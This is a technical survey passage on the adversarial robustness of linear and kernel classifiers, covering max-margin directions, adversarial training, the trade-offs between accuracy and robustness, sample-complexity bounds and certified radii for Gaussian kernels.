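The largest ℓ∞ margin also limits what any training method can achieve. Feng and Paudice prove that some linear classifier gets every training point right under attack if the ℓ∞ budget is below this margin, but none does if the budget is above it. In the example, the standard support vector machine fails on both points at a budget of 0.03, although another linear classifier withstands every budget below 1.

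The maximum-margin direction is also useful to someone attacking a different classifier. Let w* be the weight vector of the standard machine, scaled to length 1, and let γ* be its ℓ2 margin. Charles and colleagues prove that moving a training point far enough against w*, or along it for a point labelled −1, flips the prediction of every hyperplane that separates the data. The proof uses the fact that w* is a sum of terms α_i·y_i·x_i with α_i ≥ 0 and Σα_i·y_i = 0. For any other separating classifier with weights w and constant b,

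w·w* = Σα_i·y_i·(w·x_i + b) > 0

so a step against w* lowers its score too. For the training point nearest to the other classifier's boundary, a step of length γ* is always enough. In the example, that step takes u to the origin, where every classifier with b = 0 has a score of zero. An attacker who has the training data but not the classifier can compute this direction.

### Logistic regression drifts to the same boundary

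On separable data, the weights of unpenalised logistic regression grow without limit, but their direction converges. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for almost every separable dataset, this limiting direction is that of the hard-margin support vector machine. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) restates the theorem for a small constant step size, any starting point and any smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail. The theorem applies to classifiers without an intercept b. If b is included as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, it counts towards the length of w, and the limit can differ slightly from a support vector machine that doesn't penalise b.

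The exponential tail explains the result. Each gradient step adds to w a multiple of y·x for every training point, and for a well-classified point this multiple is close to e^(−y·f(x)). A point with a score of 10 contributes 7.4 times as much as one with a score of 12. Doubling the weights changes these scores to 20 and 24 and raises the ratio to 55. As the weights grow, the points nearest the boundary therefore supply nearly all of the change in w, just as the support vectors alone determine the weights of a support vector machine.

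The drift is very slow. A score s grows by an amount proportional to e^(−s) at each step, so after t steps it is about ln t. Any part of w outside the maximum-margin direction shrinks relative to the rest as 1/ln t.

For the points ±u, suppose training starts from a weight vector w of length 1 at a right angle to u. Every step adds a multiple of u, so the part of w perpendicular to u never changes. With a step size of 1 on the summed loss, the score after t steps is about ln(10t), and the part of w along u has length about ln(10t)/√5. The angle between w and u is 13.6 degrees after a thousand steps, 7.9 after a million and 4.3 after a trillion. Halving the angle requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

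A training run of practical length therefore stops before the boundary reaches the maximum-margin position. If training starts from zero weights, the model gives every label a probability of one half, so the first step sets w in proportion to Σy_i·x_i. With equal class sizes, this is the direction from one class mean to the other, which the nearest-centroid classifier uses. Further training turns the boundary towards the maximum-margin position, much as weakening the weight penalty does.

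The preference for the ℓ2 margin comes from gradient descent, not from the logistic loss. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, the one with the steepest slope in the loss. For the points ±u, the slopes are proportional to the entries of u, so coordinate descent from zero changes the first weight at every step. The resulting classifier uses only the first feature and has an ℓ∞ margin of 1, while gradient descent on the same data and loss gives a margin of 0.025.

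### Adversarial training on separable data

Suppose the budget ε is below the largest margin in its norm, so that some linear classifier withstands the attack on every training point. The robust logistic loss can then come arbitrarily close to zero, and again the weights grow without limit while their direction settles. Feng and Paudice call the limit the robust max-margin direction. It is the w of length 1 that maximises

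min over i of [ y_i·(w·x_i) − ε‖w‖* ]

In other words, it is the direction of a standard support vector machine trained on every permitted version of every training point.

For an ℓ2 budget, ‖w‖* equals 1 for every candidate w, so the attack reduces every candidate's margin by the same ε and the best w does not change. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget therefore approaches the same boundary as ordinary training. On the points ±u, this boundary remains as vulnerable to an ℓ∞ change of 0.025 as it was under ordinary training.

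Adversarial training can reach a large margin sooner than ordinary training, as *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) analyses. A point's robust logistic loss is below ln 2, about 0.693, exactly when the point is on the correct side of the boundary and more than ε from it. Once the summed robust loss is below 0.693, the margin must therefore exceed ε. If ε is 90 per cent of the largest possible margin, the classifier then has at least 90 per cent of that margin. A summed ordinary logistic loss below 0.693 guarantees only that every point is on the correct side. Li, Fang and colleagues show in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) that the step size can grow in inverse proportion to the adversarial loss while the loss still falls at every step.

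An ℓ∞ budget changes the boundary itself, because ‖w‖₁ depends on the direction of w. Feng and Paudice solve the case of a single training point, and the mirrored pair ±u has the same solution. Each weight is proportional to the amount by which the corresponding entry of u exceeds ε, or zero if it doesn't.

| Training budget ε (ℓ∞) | Weight of a weak feature relative to the first | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin |
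|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 2.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 2.12 |
| 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.108 | 1.20 |
| 0.02 or more, below 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With ε = 0.01, the final boundary withstands changes of just under 0.03, although a boundary with a margin of 1 exists. Adversarial training ensures an ℓ∞ margin above the training budget, but beyond that it maximises an ℓ2 distance. It reproduces the ℓ1-norm support vector machine only when the budget is large enough to rule out the other separating boundaries.

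Feng and Paudice credit Li and colleagues with the first proof that gradient descent finds the robust max-margin direction under an ℓ∞ budget. That proof required a step size of order e^(−√d) or smaller, up to a constant in the exponent, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features, e^(−√d) is about 4 × 10^(−44). Feng and Paudice prove the same result for every constant step size. They also show that the error in direction after t steps shrinks at least as fast as ln ln t/ln t, improving on the earlier bound of 1/√(ln t).

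They prove that no better rate holds in general, using an example with two points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1, and an attack budget of 0.25. The maximum-margin direction is (2, 1) without an attack and (1, 0) under attack, about 27 degrees away. The first point's worst-case score is w₁/4 and the second's is (w₁ + w₂)/4, so increasing w₂ raises only the second. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing w₂, but ever more slowly. After t steps, w₁ is about 4 ln t and w₂ is about 4 ln ln t. If we ignore constants, w₂ is still 19 per cent of w₁ after a million steps and 12 per cent after a trillion.

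On the points ±u, the overshooting of near-zero weights described earlier is enough to make the adversarial loss rise during training. With a budget of 0.05 and a step size of 0.1 on the average loss, the first step from zero gives each weak feature a weight of 0.001. Together these weights add 10 to ‖w‖₁, which lowers the worst-case score by 0.5. The second step overshoots zero and changes each weight to −0.0007, and the third changes it to 0.0035. Over these three steps, the adversarial loss rises from 0.693 to 0.827, then 0.903, then 1.234. A smaller step size would reduce the oscillation.

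Feng and Paudice use the same oscillation to construct a dataset on which every constant step size fails. For a run of T steps, the dataset is a single point with a first entry of 2 and 16T⁴ further entries of 1/(4T²). Steps small enough to keep the weights on the small entries stable are too small for the first weight to grow in time, and larger steps leave the loss high. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, by contrast, a step size proportional to T can bring the loss down to about 1/T², ignoring logarithmic factors, while a fixed step size guarantees only about 1/T.

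The construction rules out a universal guarantee but is weak evidence about ordinary datasets. The proof requires the number of steps T to exceed 64/ε, so a budget of ε = 0.05 needs more than 1,280 steps and about 4 × 10^13 features. It guarantees a final loss of at least ln(1 + ε/192), which is 0.00026 for that budget. Feng and Paudice report only one logistic regression run, an illustration in which the adversarial loss fell very slowly and unevenly, and their systematic experiments use neural networks.

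### The smallest distance and the average distance

Wu and Yu argue that training that maximises the smallest distance to the boundary tends to reduce the average distance, and that the average is a better indicator of robustness. Their clearest evidence is a logistic regression that separates the MNIST digits 0 and 1. Because the classes are linearly separable and the classifier is linear, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies and every distance can be computed exactly.

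As gradient descent ran, the smallest distance from a training image to the boundary rose towards that of the hard-margin support vector machine. The average distance fell for both training and test images, sharply in the first few passes through the data, and kept falling after training error had reached zero. Most images ended up closer to the boundary, and the smallest perturbations that reached it became harder to see. Test error never rose, so Wu and Yu reject overfitting as the cause.

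Much of this follows from the geometry of tilted boundaries. With b = 0, the average signed distance is largest when w points along m, the average of y_i·x_i. The first gradient step from zero weights points w in this direction, so any later turn away from m lowers the average distance. A run from zero weights should therefore show a decline, and the experiment's main contribution is to show that the decline was large on actual images.

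The two goals conflict only to the extent that m differs from the maximum-margin direction. For the points ±u, both directions lie along u, so one classifier maximises both distances. Wu and Yu say that highly symmetric datasets show no conflict, and they present the trade-off as an observation about real data.

Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers*, give an example in which the two goals do conflict. Half of all points are at (10, 0) or (−10, 0), a quarter at (1, 2) or (−1, −2), and a quarter at (1, −2) or (−1, 2). The label is the sign of the first coordinate. Suppose the training set contains one point at each of (10, 0), (−10, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and b is zero. The maximum-margin direction is then (1, 2), with a smallest ℓ2 distance of 2.24 and an average of 3.35. The direction that maximises the average is (11, 2), with a smallest distance of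 1.34 and an average of 5.59. Robust accuracy on the whole population depends on the budget:

| ℓ2 budget | Maximum margin | Maximum average |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.63 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.63 to 1.34 | 75% | 75% |
| 1.34 to 2.24 | 75% | 50% |
| 2.24 to 4.47 | 50% | 50% |
| 4.47 to 9.84 | 0% | 50% |

The maximum-margin classifier is better only at budgets between 1.34 and 2.24. However, its 25 per cent error without an attack arises because the training set happens to omit the points at (1, −2) and (−1, 2). Including them changes the maximum-margin direction to (1, 0), which classifies every point correctly. With 40 training points, ten of them independent draws of a near pair, the chance that all ten pairs have the same orientation is about 0.2 per cent. The other classifier's advantage at small budgets is therefore due to scarce data. Its advantage at large budgets comes from the distant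 points at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), which account for most of the high average.

Both papers turn the average into a training objective. Olfat and Aswani subtract a multiple of the average y·f(x) from the support vector machine's objective. The extra term is linear, so the problem stays convex, and every training point affects the boundary, not just the support vectors. Wu and Yu fix the length of w at 1 and cap each point's distance at a chosen limit so that a few distant points cannot dominate. The cap makes their objective non-convex. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, their method raised the average distance for multiclass logistic regression to two or three times its value under standard training.

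Their evidence for neural networks is weaker because they could only estimate the distances. The average distance fell during training in five of six models, two of which were linear. The exception was a convolutional network on MNIST, whose figures are doubtful. If a share p of the test points withstands every perturbation up to ε, the average distance must be at least pε. The network kept an accuracy of 87.5 per cent under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2, which would imply an average distance of at least 1.75, but the estimated average was 1.01. Either the estimate was far too low or the attack missed many adversarial examples.

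## What robustness costs a linear classifier in data and accuracy

How well a classifier performs on new points under attack depends on its margin on the training points, the distribution of the data and the number of training points. Theorists have studied distributions simple enough that they can calculate or bound both ordinary and robust accuracy. For some of these distributions, no classifier can have high accuracy of both kinds. For others such a classifier exists, but finding it takes more training data than finding one with high ordinary accuracy alone.

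### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Given y, the other d features are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. The points ±u in the last section had a similar structure, without the noise.

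With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2 per cent of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right 99.87 per cent of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which changes the mean of the average to −0.03y and reduces its accuracy to 0.13 per cent. The first feature's accuracy stays at 95 per cent for every budget below 1, because a change smaller than 1 cannot alter its sign.

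| ℓ∞ budget | Average of the weak features | First feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

Using both kinds of feature does not help. The most accurate classifier for this task weights each feature by the evidence it gives, with the score 2.94·x₁ + 0.06·(sum of the weak features). Its accuracy falls from 99.95 per cent without an attack to about 0.5 per cent at a budget of 0.06.

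The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not. If its ordinary error rate is at most R, its robust accuracy at any ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more is at most

R·p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent has at most 76 per cent. At 95 per cent ordinary accuracy, the bound on robust accuracy is also 95 per cent, and a classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it.

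The proof uses one fixed attack, which shifts each weak feature by 2η against the label and leaves x₁ unchanged. The weak features then have exactly the distribution they would have in the other class. Let A be the rate at which the classifier predicts the opposite class to the weak features when x₁ agrees with them, and B the same rate when x₁ disagrees with them. Without an attack, the weak features indicate the right class, so the error rate is pA + (1 − p)B. Under attack, they indicate the wrong class, so the classifier is right only when it predicts the opposite class. Since x₁ now agrees with them only when it is wrong, the accuracy is (1 − p)A + pB. Because p is at least one half, each coefficient in this accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the matching coefficient in the error rate. The accuracy under attack is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the error rate without an attack.

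More training data cannot remove this trade-off, because the argument does not depend on how the classifier is trained. It doesn't require normal distributions either, only that the attacker can shift one class's weak features onto the other's. The independence of the weak features matters more, because it makes their average so accurate. If every pair of them had a correlation of just 0.01, the average would be right only 62 per cent of the time, and no other linear combination would do better. Neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly correlated, so the number of pixels is a poor guide to how much accuracy weak features can add.

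Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical model rules out by assumption any classifier that is both accurate and robust, whereas human vision suggests that one exists for images. They reply that people score below trained models on some benchmarks, and that trained models may rely on fragile features even where robust ones would be enough.

### What training does in this model

A second theorem shows that a soft-margin support vector machine learns the fragile solution. It assumes that η is at least 4/√d, p is at most 0.975 and the weight penalty gives w a length of 1. Minimising the expected hinge loss then gives more than 99 per cent ordinary accuracy but less than 1 per cent robust accuracy at a budget of 2η.

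By symmetry, all the weak features get the same weight, so their sum divided by √d acts as a single feature, with mean 4y and variance 1 when η = 4/√d. Putting all the weight on this feature gives an expected hinge loss below 0.0004. A classifier that gives it a weight below 1/√2 has a loss above 0.016·(1 − p), or 0.0008 for p = 0.95, because that weight is too small to compensate for the cases in which x₁ is wrong.

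Adversarial training reverses the choice, because it gives zero weight to features whose class means are too close together relative to the perturbation budget. The class means of each weak feature differ by 2η, so with a budget of η the classifier ignores all the weak features and uses only x₁. Tsipras and colleagues state the result for training budgets of 2η or more and say that the proofs adapt easily to logistic regression.

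They looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that separate the MNIST digits 5 and 7. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels whose correlation was above a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training could have produced the same weights, so its lower robustness suggests a limit in the loss or the training run rather than in linear classifiers.

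### When a robust classifier exists but data are scarce

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task on which a linear classifier can be both accurate and robust. Each point is x = yθ + noise, where θ is an unknown vector of length √d and the noise in each feature is normal with standard deviation σ. The learner averages y·x over n training points and uses the result as the weight vector w.

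Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 6 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. With w = θ, the score y·f(x) has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 600. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.25 can lower the score by at most 2,500, so the classifier makes almost no mistakes even under attack.

If w instead comes from a single training point, each weight is the correct +1 or −1 plus noise six times as large. On a new point, y·f(x) still averages about 10,000, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to θ and mostly cancels. Its standard deviation rises to about 3,650, which leaves an accuracy of 99.7 per cent. The attacker moves each feature by 0.25 against the sign of its learned weight, which lowers the score by 0.25‖w‖₁. The noise does not cancel in ‖w‖₁, because that norm sums absolute values. The average absolute weight is 4.85, so the score falls by 0.25 · 48,500, or about 12,100, and robust accuracy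 is only about 28 per cent.

More training points reduce the noise in w. In the next table, d increases and σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), which keeps the ordinary task equally hard.

| Features d | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy, one training point | Robust accuracy, one training point (ε = 0.25) | Training points for 99% robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 6 | 99.7% | 28% | 5 |
| 10⁶ | 19 | 99.7% | 0% | 23 |
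| 10⁸ | 60 | 99.7% | 0% | 172 |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that for budgets between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼, a number of training points proportional to ε²√d is enough for this averaging method. At smaller budgets a single point is enough. They also prove that no learning method can do much better when σ is proportional to d^(1/4) and the entries of θ come from a standard normal distribution. If n is below a constant times

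ε²√d / log d

the expected robust error of any method is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, practically the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

This lower bound holds because the training data leave θ uncertain. Given the data, a new point from class +1 has a normal distribution around some vector z, and one from class −1 has the same distribution around −z. The vector z is the average of the y·x, shrunk towards zero by the factor n/(σ² + n). If no entry of z exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract y·z from each new point, which gives both classes the same distribution around zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. The entries of z are typically of size √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when there are few training points. For d = 10⁸, σ = 60 and ε = 0.25, every method trained on six points has an expected robust error of at least 46 per cent, although six points are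 ample for ordinary accuracy.

The attack needs only one perturbation per class. Each perturbation depends on the training data but not on the classifier, so the attack transfers to any model trained on the same data.

### A cost that falls only on linear classifiers

The lower bound for Gaussian data applies to all learners, but under a different distribution, robustness can require extra training data only for linear ones. In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, each feature j is +1 or −1 and equals y·θ_j with probability ½ + τ, where θ is an unknown vector of +1s and −1s. For τ above a constant times d^(−1/4), one training point is again enough for 99 per cent ordinary accuracy.

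With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each feature matches 60 per cent of the time, so its mean is ±0.2. Half the ℓ∞ distance between the class means is therefore also 0.2. At that budget, adversarial training of a linear classifier breaks down, however much training data is available. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier achieves a small robust error once ε exceeds 3τ. At smaller budgets, a linear learner needs on the order of ε²d/log d training points. Since ε is at most about d^(−1/4) here, that number is at most about √d/log d, much as in the Gaussian model.

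Adding a nonlinear step that replaces each feature by its sign before the linear classifier is applied restores the original input exactly for every ε below 1. Robustness then requires no extra data and no loss of accuracy, and one training point is enough for 99 per cent robust accuracy, as it is for standard accuracy. The fragility in this model therefore comes from the linear classifier rather than the data.

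MNIST images resemble this second model because most of their pixels are nearly black or white. A neural network needed far fewer MNIST images to become robust when Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed thresholding layer in front of it. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10's colour photographs. Robustness results on MNIST under ℓ∞ attacks are therefore a poor guide to harder image tasks.

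### Bounds that grow with the number of features

Both models assume a specific data distribution. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, instead measure how easily a class of classifiers can fit noise. They assign each of the n training points a random sign, find the classifier whose scores best match the signs, and average the quality of that match over all choices of signs. This average is the Rademacher complexity. If it is low, the loss on new points is close to the training loss for every classifier in the class.

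For linear classifiers under an ℓ∞ attack, the quantity to match is the worst-case score y·(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. Suppose that training limits the ℓ_r norm of w to W, and let 1/r + 1/q = 1. The attack then raises the complexity by at most

εW·d^(1/q) / √n

The term ε‖w‖₁ is the same for every training point, so the random signs multiply it by their average, which is typically about 1/√n in size. The factor W·d^(1/q) is the largest value that ‖w‖₁ can reach under the limit. With an ℓ2 limit, this maximum is W√d, reached when all weights are equal in size. With an ℓ1 limit, it is W, which does not depend on d.

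Yin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, showing that the complexity under attack is at least the ordinary complexity and at least a constant fraction of the added term. In their experiments, they trained linear classifiers on samples of 1,000 MNIST images. The gap between training and test error under attack grew with the number of features, and an ℓ1 penalty reduced it.

The factor √d overstates the contrast with ordinary training in some cases. The ordinary complexity with an ℓ2 limit does not contain d explicitly, but it is proportional to the length of the inputs, which usually grows with their number of features. Suppose an image has 784 pixels with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.3, and ε = 0.1. The image has length 8.4, so the ordinary complexity is at most 8.4W/√n, and the attack adds at most 2.8W/√n. Adding pixels at the same root-mean-square brightness multiplies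 both bounds by the same factor. Tanay and Griffin's objection to the linear explanation is similar.

The VC dimension, a different measure of complexity, is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Cullina and colleagues proved in 2018 that for linear classifiers in d dimensions it is d + 1 with or without an attack. In the worst case, ordinary training therefore needs about as much data as robust training. Robust training can need more data only on distributions that are easy to learn without an attack, such as those with a large margin.

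### Data that a linear classifier can separate robustly

*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies distributions for which some linear classifier classifies every possible point correctly, even under attack. Neither overlapping classes nor a conflict between accuracy and robustness can therefore explain a need for more data. The paper also assumes that the spread of the data is at most a fixed multiple ρ of the ℓ2 margin.

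The hard-margin support vector machine then has an expected ordinary error of at most a constant times ρ²/n, where n is the sample size, whatever the number of features d. But for every learning method and every n, there is a distribution of this kind on which the expected robust error is at least a constant times d/n. This lower bound holds for perturbation budgets measured in any ℓp norm with p > 1, including ℓ∞.

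In the hard distributions, the perturbation budget equals the largest margin that any hyperplane can have, so only one of the many hyperplanes that separate the classes withstands every attack. Finding it requires training points very close to the edge of each class, and the number needed grows with d. The distribution may differ for each n, so the bound is not a learning curve for any particular dataset.

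If the data allow a margin larger than the budget, a simple method does much better. The perceptron goes through the training points and adds y·x to w whenever it misclassifies one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues move each point to its worst perturbation, then apply the same rule to the perturbed point. The expected robust error is at most a constant times (D/γ)²/n, where γ is the ℓ2 margin that remains after the attack and D is the largest ℓ2 distance between any two permitted perturbed points.

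They describe this bound as independent of dimension, which is accurate for an ℓ2 budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the bound depends on dimension through D, because opposite corners of the cube of allowed perturbations around a single point are 2ε√d apart. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, D is at least 5.6. The bound stays the same as d grows only if the remaining margin γ grows as fast as D.

This gap has a different origin from the gap for Gaussian data. Gaussian classes overlap, so even the best classifier makes some errors, and it makes more under attack. Dan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the excess error from limited data scales with this lowest possible error. For example, if the class means are each 3 standard deviations from the best boundary and the ℓ2 budget is 1 standard deviation, the lowest possible error is 0.13 per cent without an attack and 2.3 per cent with one. Up to constants,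 robust training can then have about 17 times as much excess error for the same n. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not assume Gaussian data and find a gap even when the lowest possible error is zero both with and without an attack, but only for linear classifiers. They extend the perceptron bound to kernel classifiers, with the remaining margin measured in feature space, and leave a matching lower bound for later work.

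### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

Most of these bounds contain unknown constants, so they show how the extra data needed or the accuracy lost grows, but not how large it is. Exact values are often available when the number of features and the number of training points grow in a fixed ratio. This is possible because sums over thousands of independent features barely vary, which is also why the table for Gaussian data could give one typical accuracy for each row.

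*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* uses this limit to study attacks on a trained classifier with weights w when a second linear classifier, the target, with weights v, defines the true labels. Both have b = 0. A perturbation counts as consistent if it changes the prediction without changing the target score, so v·δ must be zero. The smallest consistent perturbation has size

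|w·x| / min over μ of ‖w − μv‖*

This is the usual distance formula, except that the attacker can use only the part of w that is not a multiple of v. Under ℓ2, the denominator is ‖w‖₂·sin θ, where θ is the angle between v and w. At θ = 30°, the attacker needs twice the usual budget, and at θ = 0 no consistent attack exists.

Keeping the score is a stricter condition than keeping the label. Take v = (1, 1), w = (3, 1) and x = (1, 0), so that both classifiers give the label +1. The ℓ∞ budget needed depends on what the attacker must preserve:

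- Without restrictions, a budget of 0.75 is enough. It moves x to (0.25, −0.75), where the true label is −1 as well.
- To keep the true label, the attacker needs slightly more than 1. The point (−0.01, 0.03) is on the trained classifier's boundary and still has a positive target score.
- To keep the target score at 1, the attacker needs 1.5, which moves x to (−0.5, 1.5).

The error from label-preserving attacks is therefore at least the robust error from consistent attacks and at most the usual robust error.

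The distance formula holds for any data, but calculating the probability that a random point is vulnerable requires a distribution. Suppose the d features are independent and normal with variance 1/d, so a typical input has a length of about 1. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the share of points with a consistent attack is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within ε√d·sin θ of zero. With d = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and θ = 30 degrees, 38 per cent of points have a consistent attack, compared with 68 per cent for unrestricted attacks. Raising ε to 0.05 increases the share with a consistent attack to 99 per cent. For any fixed ε and θ above zero, this share approaches 100 per cent as d grows.

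If the classifier approaches the target as the training set grows, the angle shrinks, so this formula links robustness to the amount of data. A consistent attack exploits the error in w that results from limited data. Penalising the dual norm of w also limits this error.

The paper also analyses robust training when the observed features are transformations of hidden variables, a setting close to the random-feature models used to approximate kernels. Adding features could improve overall robustness while making some subsets of inputs more vulnerable, and the trends could reverse when features greatly outnumbered training points. These results assume Gaussian inputs.

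### Exact learning curves during adversarial training

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) also studies large d but follows the classifier throughout training. The data come from two Gaussian classes, whose means and covariance matrices may differ as long as the two matrices share their principal directions. Each step of adversarial training uses an ℓ2 budget and a new data point, so the number of steps equals the number of training points.

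The individual steps are random, but as d grows, the expected worst-case loss on new data approaches a predictable curve. Sabelli obtains that curve from a system of differential equations, whose solution also gives the distance from the best robust classifier. In simulations of logistic regression, the measured loss moved closer to the predicted curve as d increased. The equations describe exactly how much data one training method uses, whereas the earlier lower bounds apply to every method. Sabelli cites several studies that derived exact limits for Gaussian data and Gaussian mixtures.

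The most detailed results concern linear regression with squared loss on a single Gaussian class, so they apply to classification only by analogy. In ordinary regression without noise in the targets, a small enough constant step size brings the weights steadily closer to the solution, but no constant step size guarantees this under attack. Even at the best robust solution, the attacker causes an error on each new point, and the resulting step moves the weights away again, whereas at the ordinary solution every error is zero and the weights don't change.

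The expanded robust squared loss given earlier contains the term 2ε‖w‖₂·|y − w·x|. This term affects the weights much like a ridge penalty whose strength is proportional to the current error divided by ‖w‖₂, so the penalty changes during training. If this ratio settles, the final weights are those of an ordinary ridge regression, and Sabelli gives an equation for the penalty strength. That strength depends on the step size, so two training runs with the same data distribution and budget can end with different amounts of regularisation.

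## What a small input change does to a kernel classifier

A perturbation can change a linear classifier's score by at most the size of the perturbation times the dual norm of the weight vector w. A kernel classifier is linear in the feature vector φ(x), but the attacker can change only the input x. To bound the change in its score, we need to know how far a change in x can move φ(x) and how much that move can change the score.

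### The function-norm bound

In feature space, the score is the dot product of the classifier's weight vector with φ(x), plus a constant b if the model has one. A perturbation δ changes φ(x) to φ(x+δ) and leaves b alone, so the score changes by the dot product of the weight vector with φ(x+δ) − φ(x). The length of the weight vector is the function norm ‖f‖, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

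|f(x+δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖φ(x+δ) − φ(x)‖

We can compute the last factor without φ, because its square expands into kernel values:

‖φ(x+δ) − φ(x)‖² = k(x+δ, x+δ) + k(x, x) − 2k(x+δ, x)

With γ = 1/(2σ²), the Gaussian kernel is exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), so a large γ means a short length scale. The similarity of any input to itself is 1, and therefore

‖φ(x+δ) − φ(x)‖ = √(2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖²))

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm. The predicted class cannot change while ‖f‖ times this distance stays below |f(x)|. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives a guaranteed radius:

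r = √( (1/γ) · ln( 1 / (1 − f(x)²/(2‖f‖²)) ) )

Suppose f(x) = 1 and ‖f‖ = 4. An attacker must then move the features by at least 0.25, so exp(−γ‖δ‖²) must fall to 1 − 1/32, or about 0.969. This requires a perturbation of length 0.80 when γ = 0.05, but only 0.08 when γ = 5. When |f(x)| is small compared with ‖f‖, the radius is close to σ|f(x)|/‖f‖, which is the linear distance formula multiplied by the length scale σ.

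For an ℓ∞ budget, the guarantee shrinks as the number of features grows. Changing each of d features by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d, so a guaranteed ℓ2 radius of r gives a guaranteed ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. With 784 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 0.80 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.028, or about seven brightness steps.

The Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖/σ) gives a smaller radius than the Gaussian kernel for the same score and norm. For small perturbations, its feature distance √(2 − 2exp(−‖δ‖/σ)) grows with the square root of ‖δ‖, while the Gaussian kernel's grows in proportion to ‖δ‖. With f(x) = 1, ‖f‖ = 4 and the length scale that corresponds to γ = 0.05, the radius is 0.10. The smaller radius does not mean that Laplacian classifiers are less robust than Gaussian ones, because norms in the two kernels' feature spaces are not comparable.

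Comparing two values of γ at the same norm is misleading for a similar reason, since a model trained with a different γ has a different norm. Take two training points a distance 1 apart with labels +1 and −1, and let the classifier be the kernel support vector machine without b, whose scores there are exactly +1 and −1. Its boundary lies halfway between them for every γ, so each point's true distance to the boundary is 0.5. The squared norm is 2/(1 − e^(−γ)), which gives these radii:

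| γ | ‖f‖ | Guaranteed radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.40 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.455 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.239 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 0.076 | 0.5 |

Raising γ from 0.05 to 5 now halves the radius instead of dividing it by ten. A wide kernel (small γ) maps the two points close together in feature space, so the classifier needs a large norm to give them opposite scores. The guarantee is nearly exact for the wide kernel because the classifier is almost linear over such a short distance.

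### Why the guarantee is usually too cautious

The bound would be exact if the attacker could move φ(x) directly opposite to the weight vector, but usually no input produces the resulting vector. The quadratic kernel from the introduction maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²), so the square of the second coordinate always equals twice the product of the other two. For example, the input (1, 2) maps to about (1, 2.83, 4), but no input maps to (1, 2.7, 4). In general, inputs with d features map to a surface of at most d dimensions, while the feature space of a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many.

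With a Gaussian kernel, every transformed input also has length 1, and the dot product of any two is positive, so any two are less than √2 apart. A classifier with a single training point z, a coefficient of 1 and no constant b has the score k(x, z), which is positive everywhere, so no perturbation changes the predicted class. But at z the score and the norm ‖f‖ are both 1, so the formula guarantees a radius of only √(ln 2/γ), which is 3.7 for γ = 0.05. This is the largest radius the formula can guarantee for any Gaussian classifier without b, because |f(x)| never exceeds ‖f‖.

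The norm also depends on training points that are too far from an input to noticeably affect its score. Suppose γ = 5 and the n training points are so far apart that their similarities are practically zero. If each has a score of +1 or −1, then ‖f‖ is about √n. The guaranteed radius at each point is 0.032 with 100 training points and 0.0032 with 10,000, even though adding distant points leaves the boundary near the existing ones practically unchanged.

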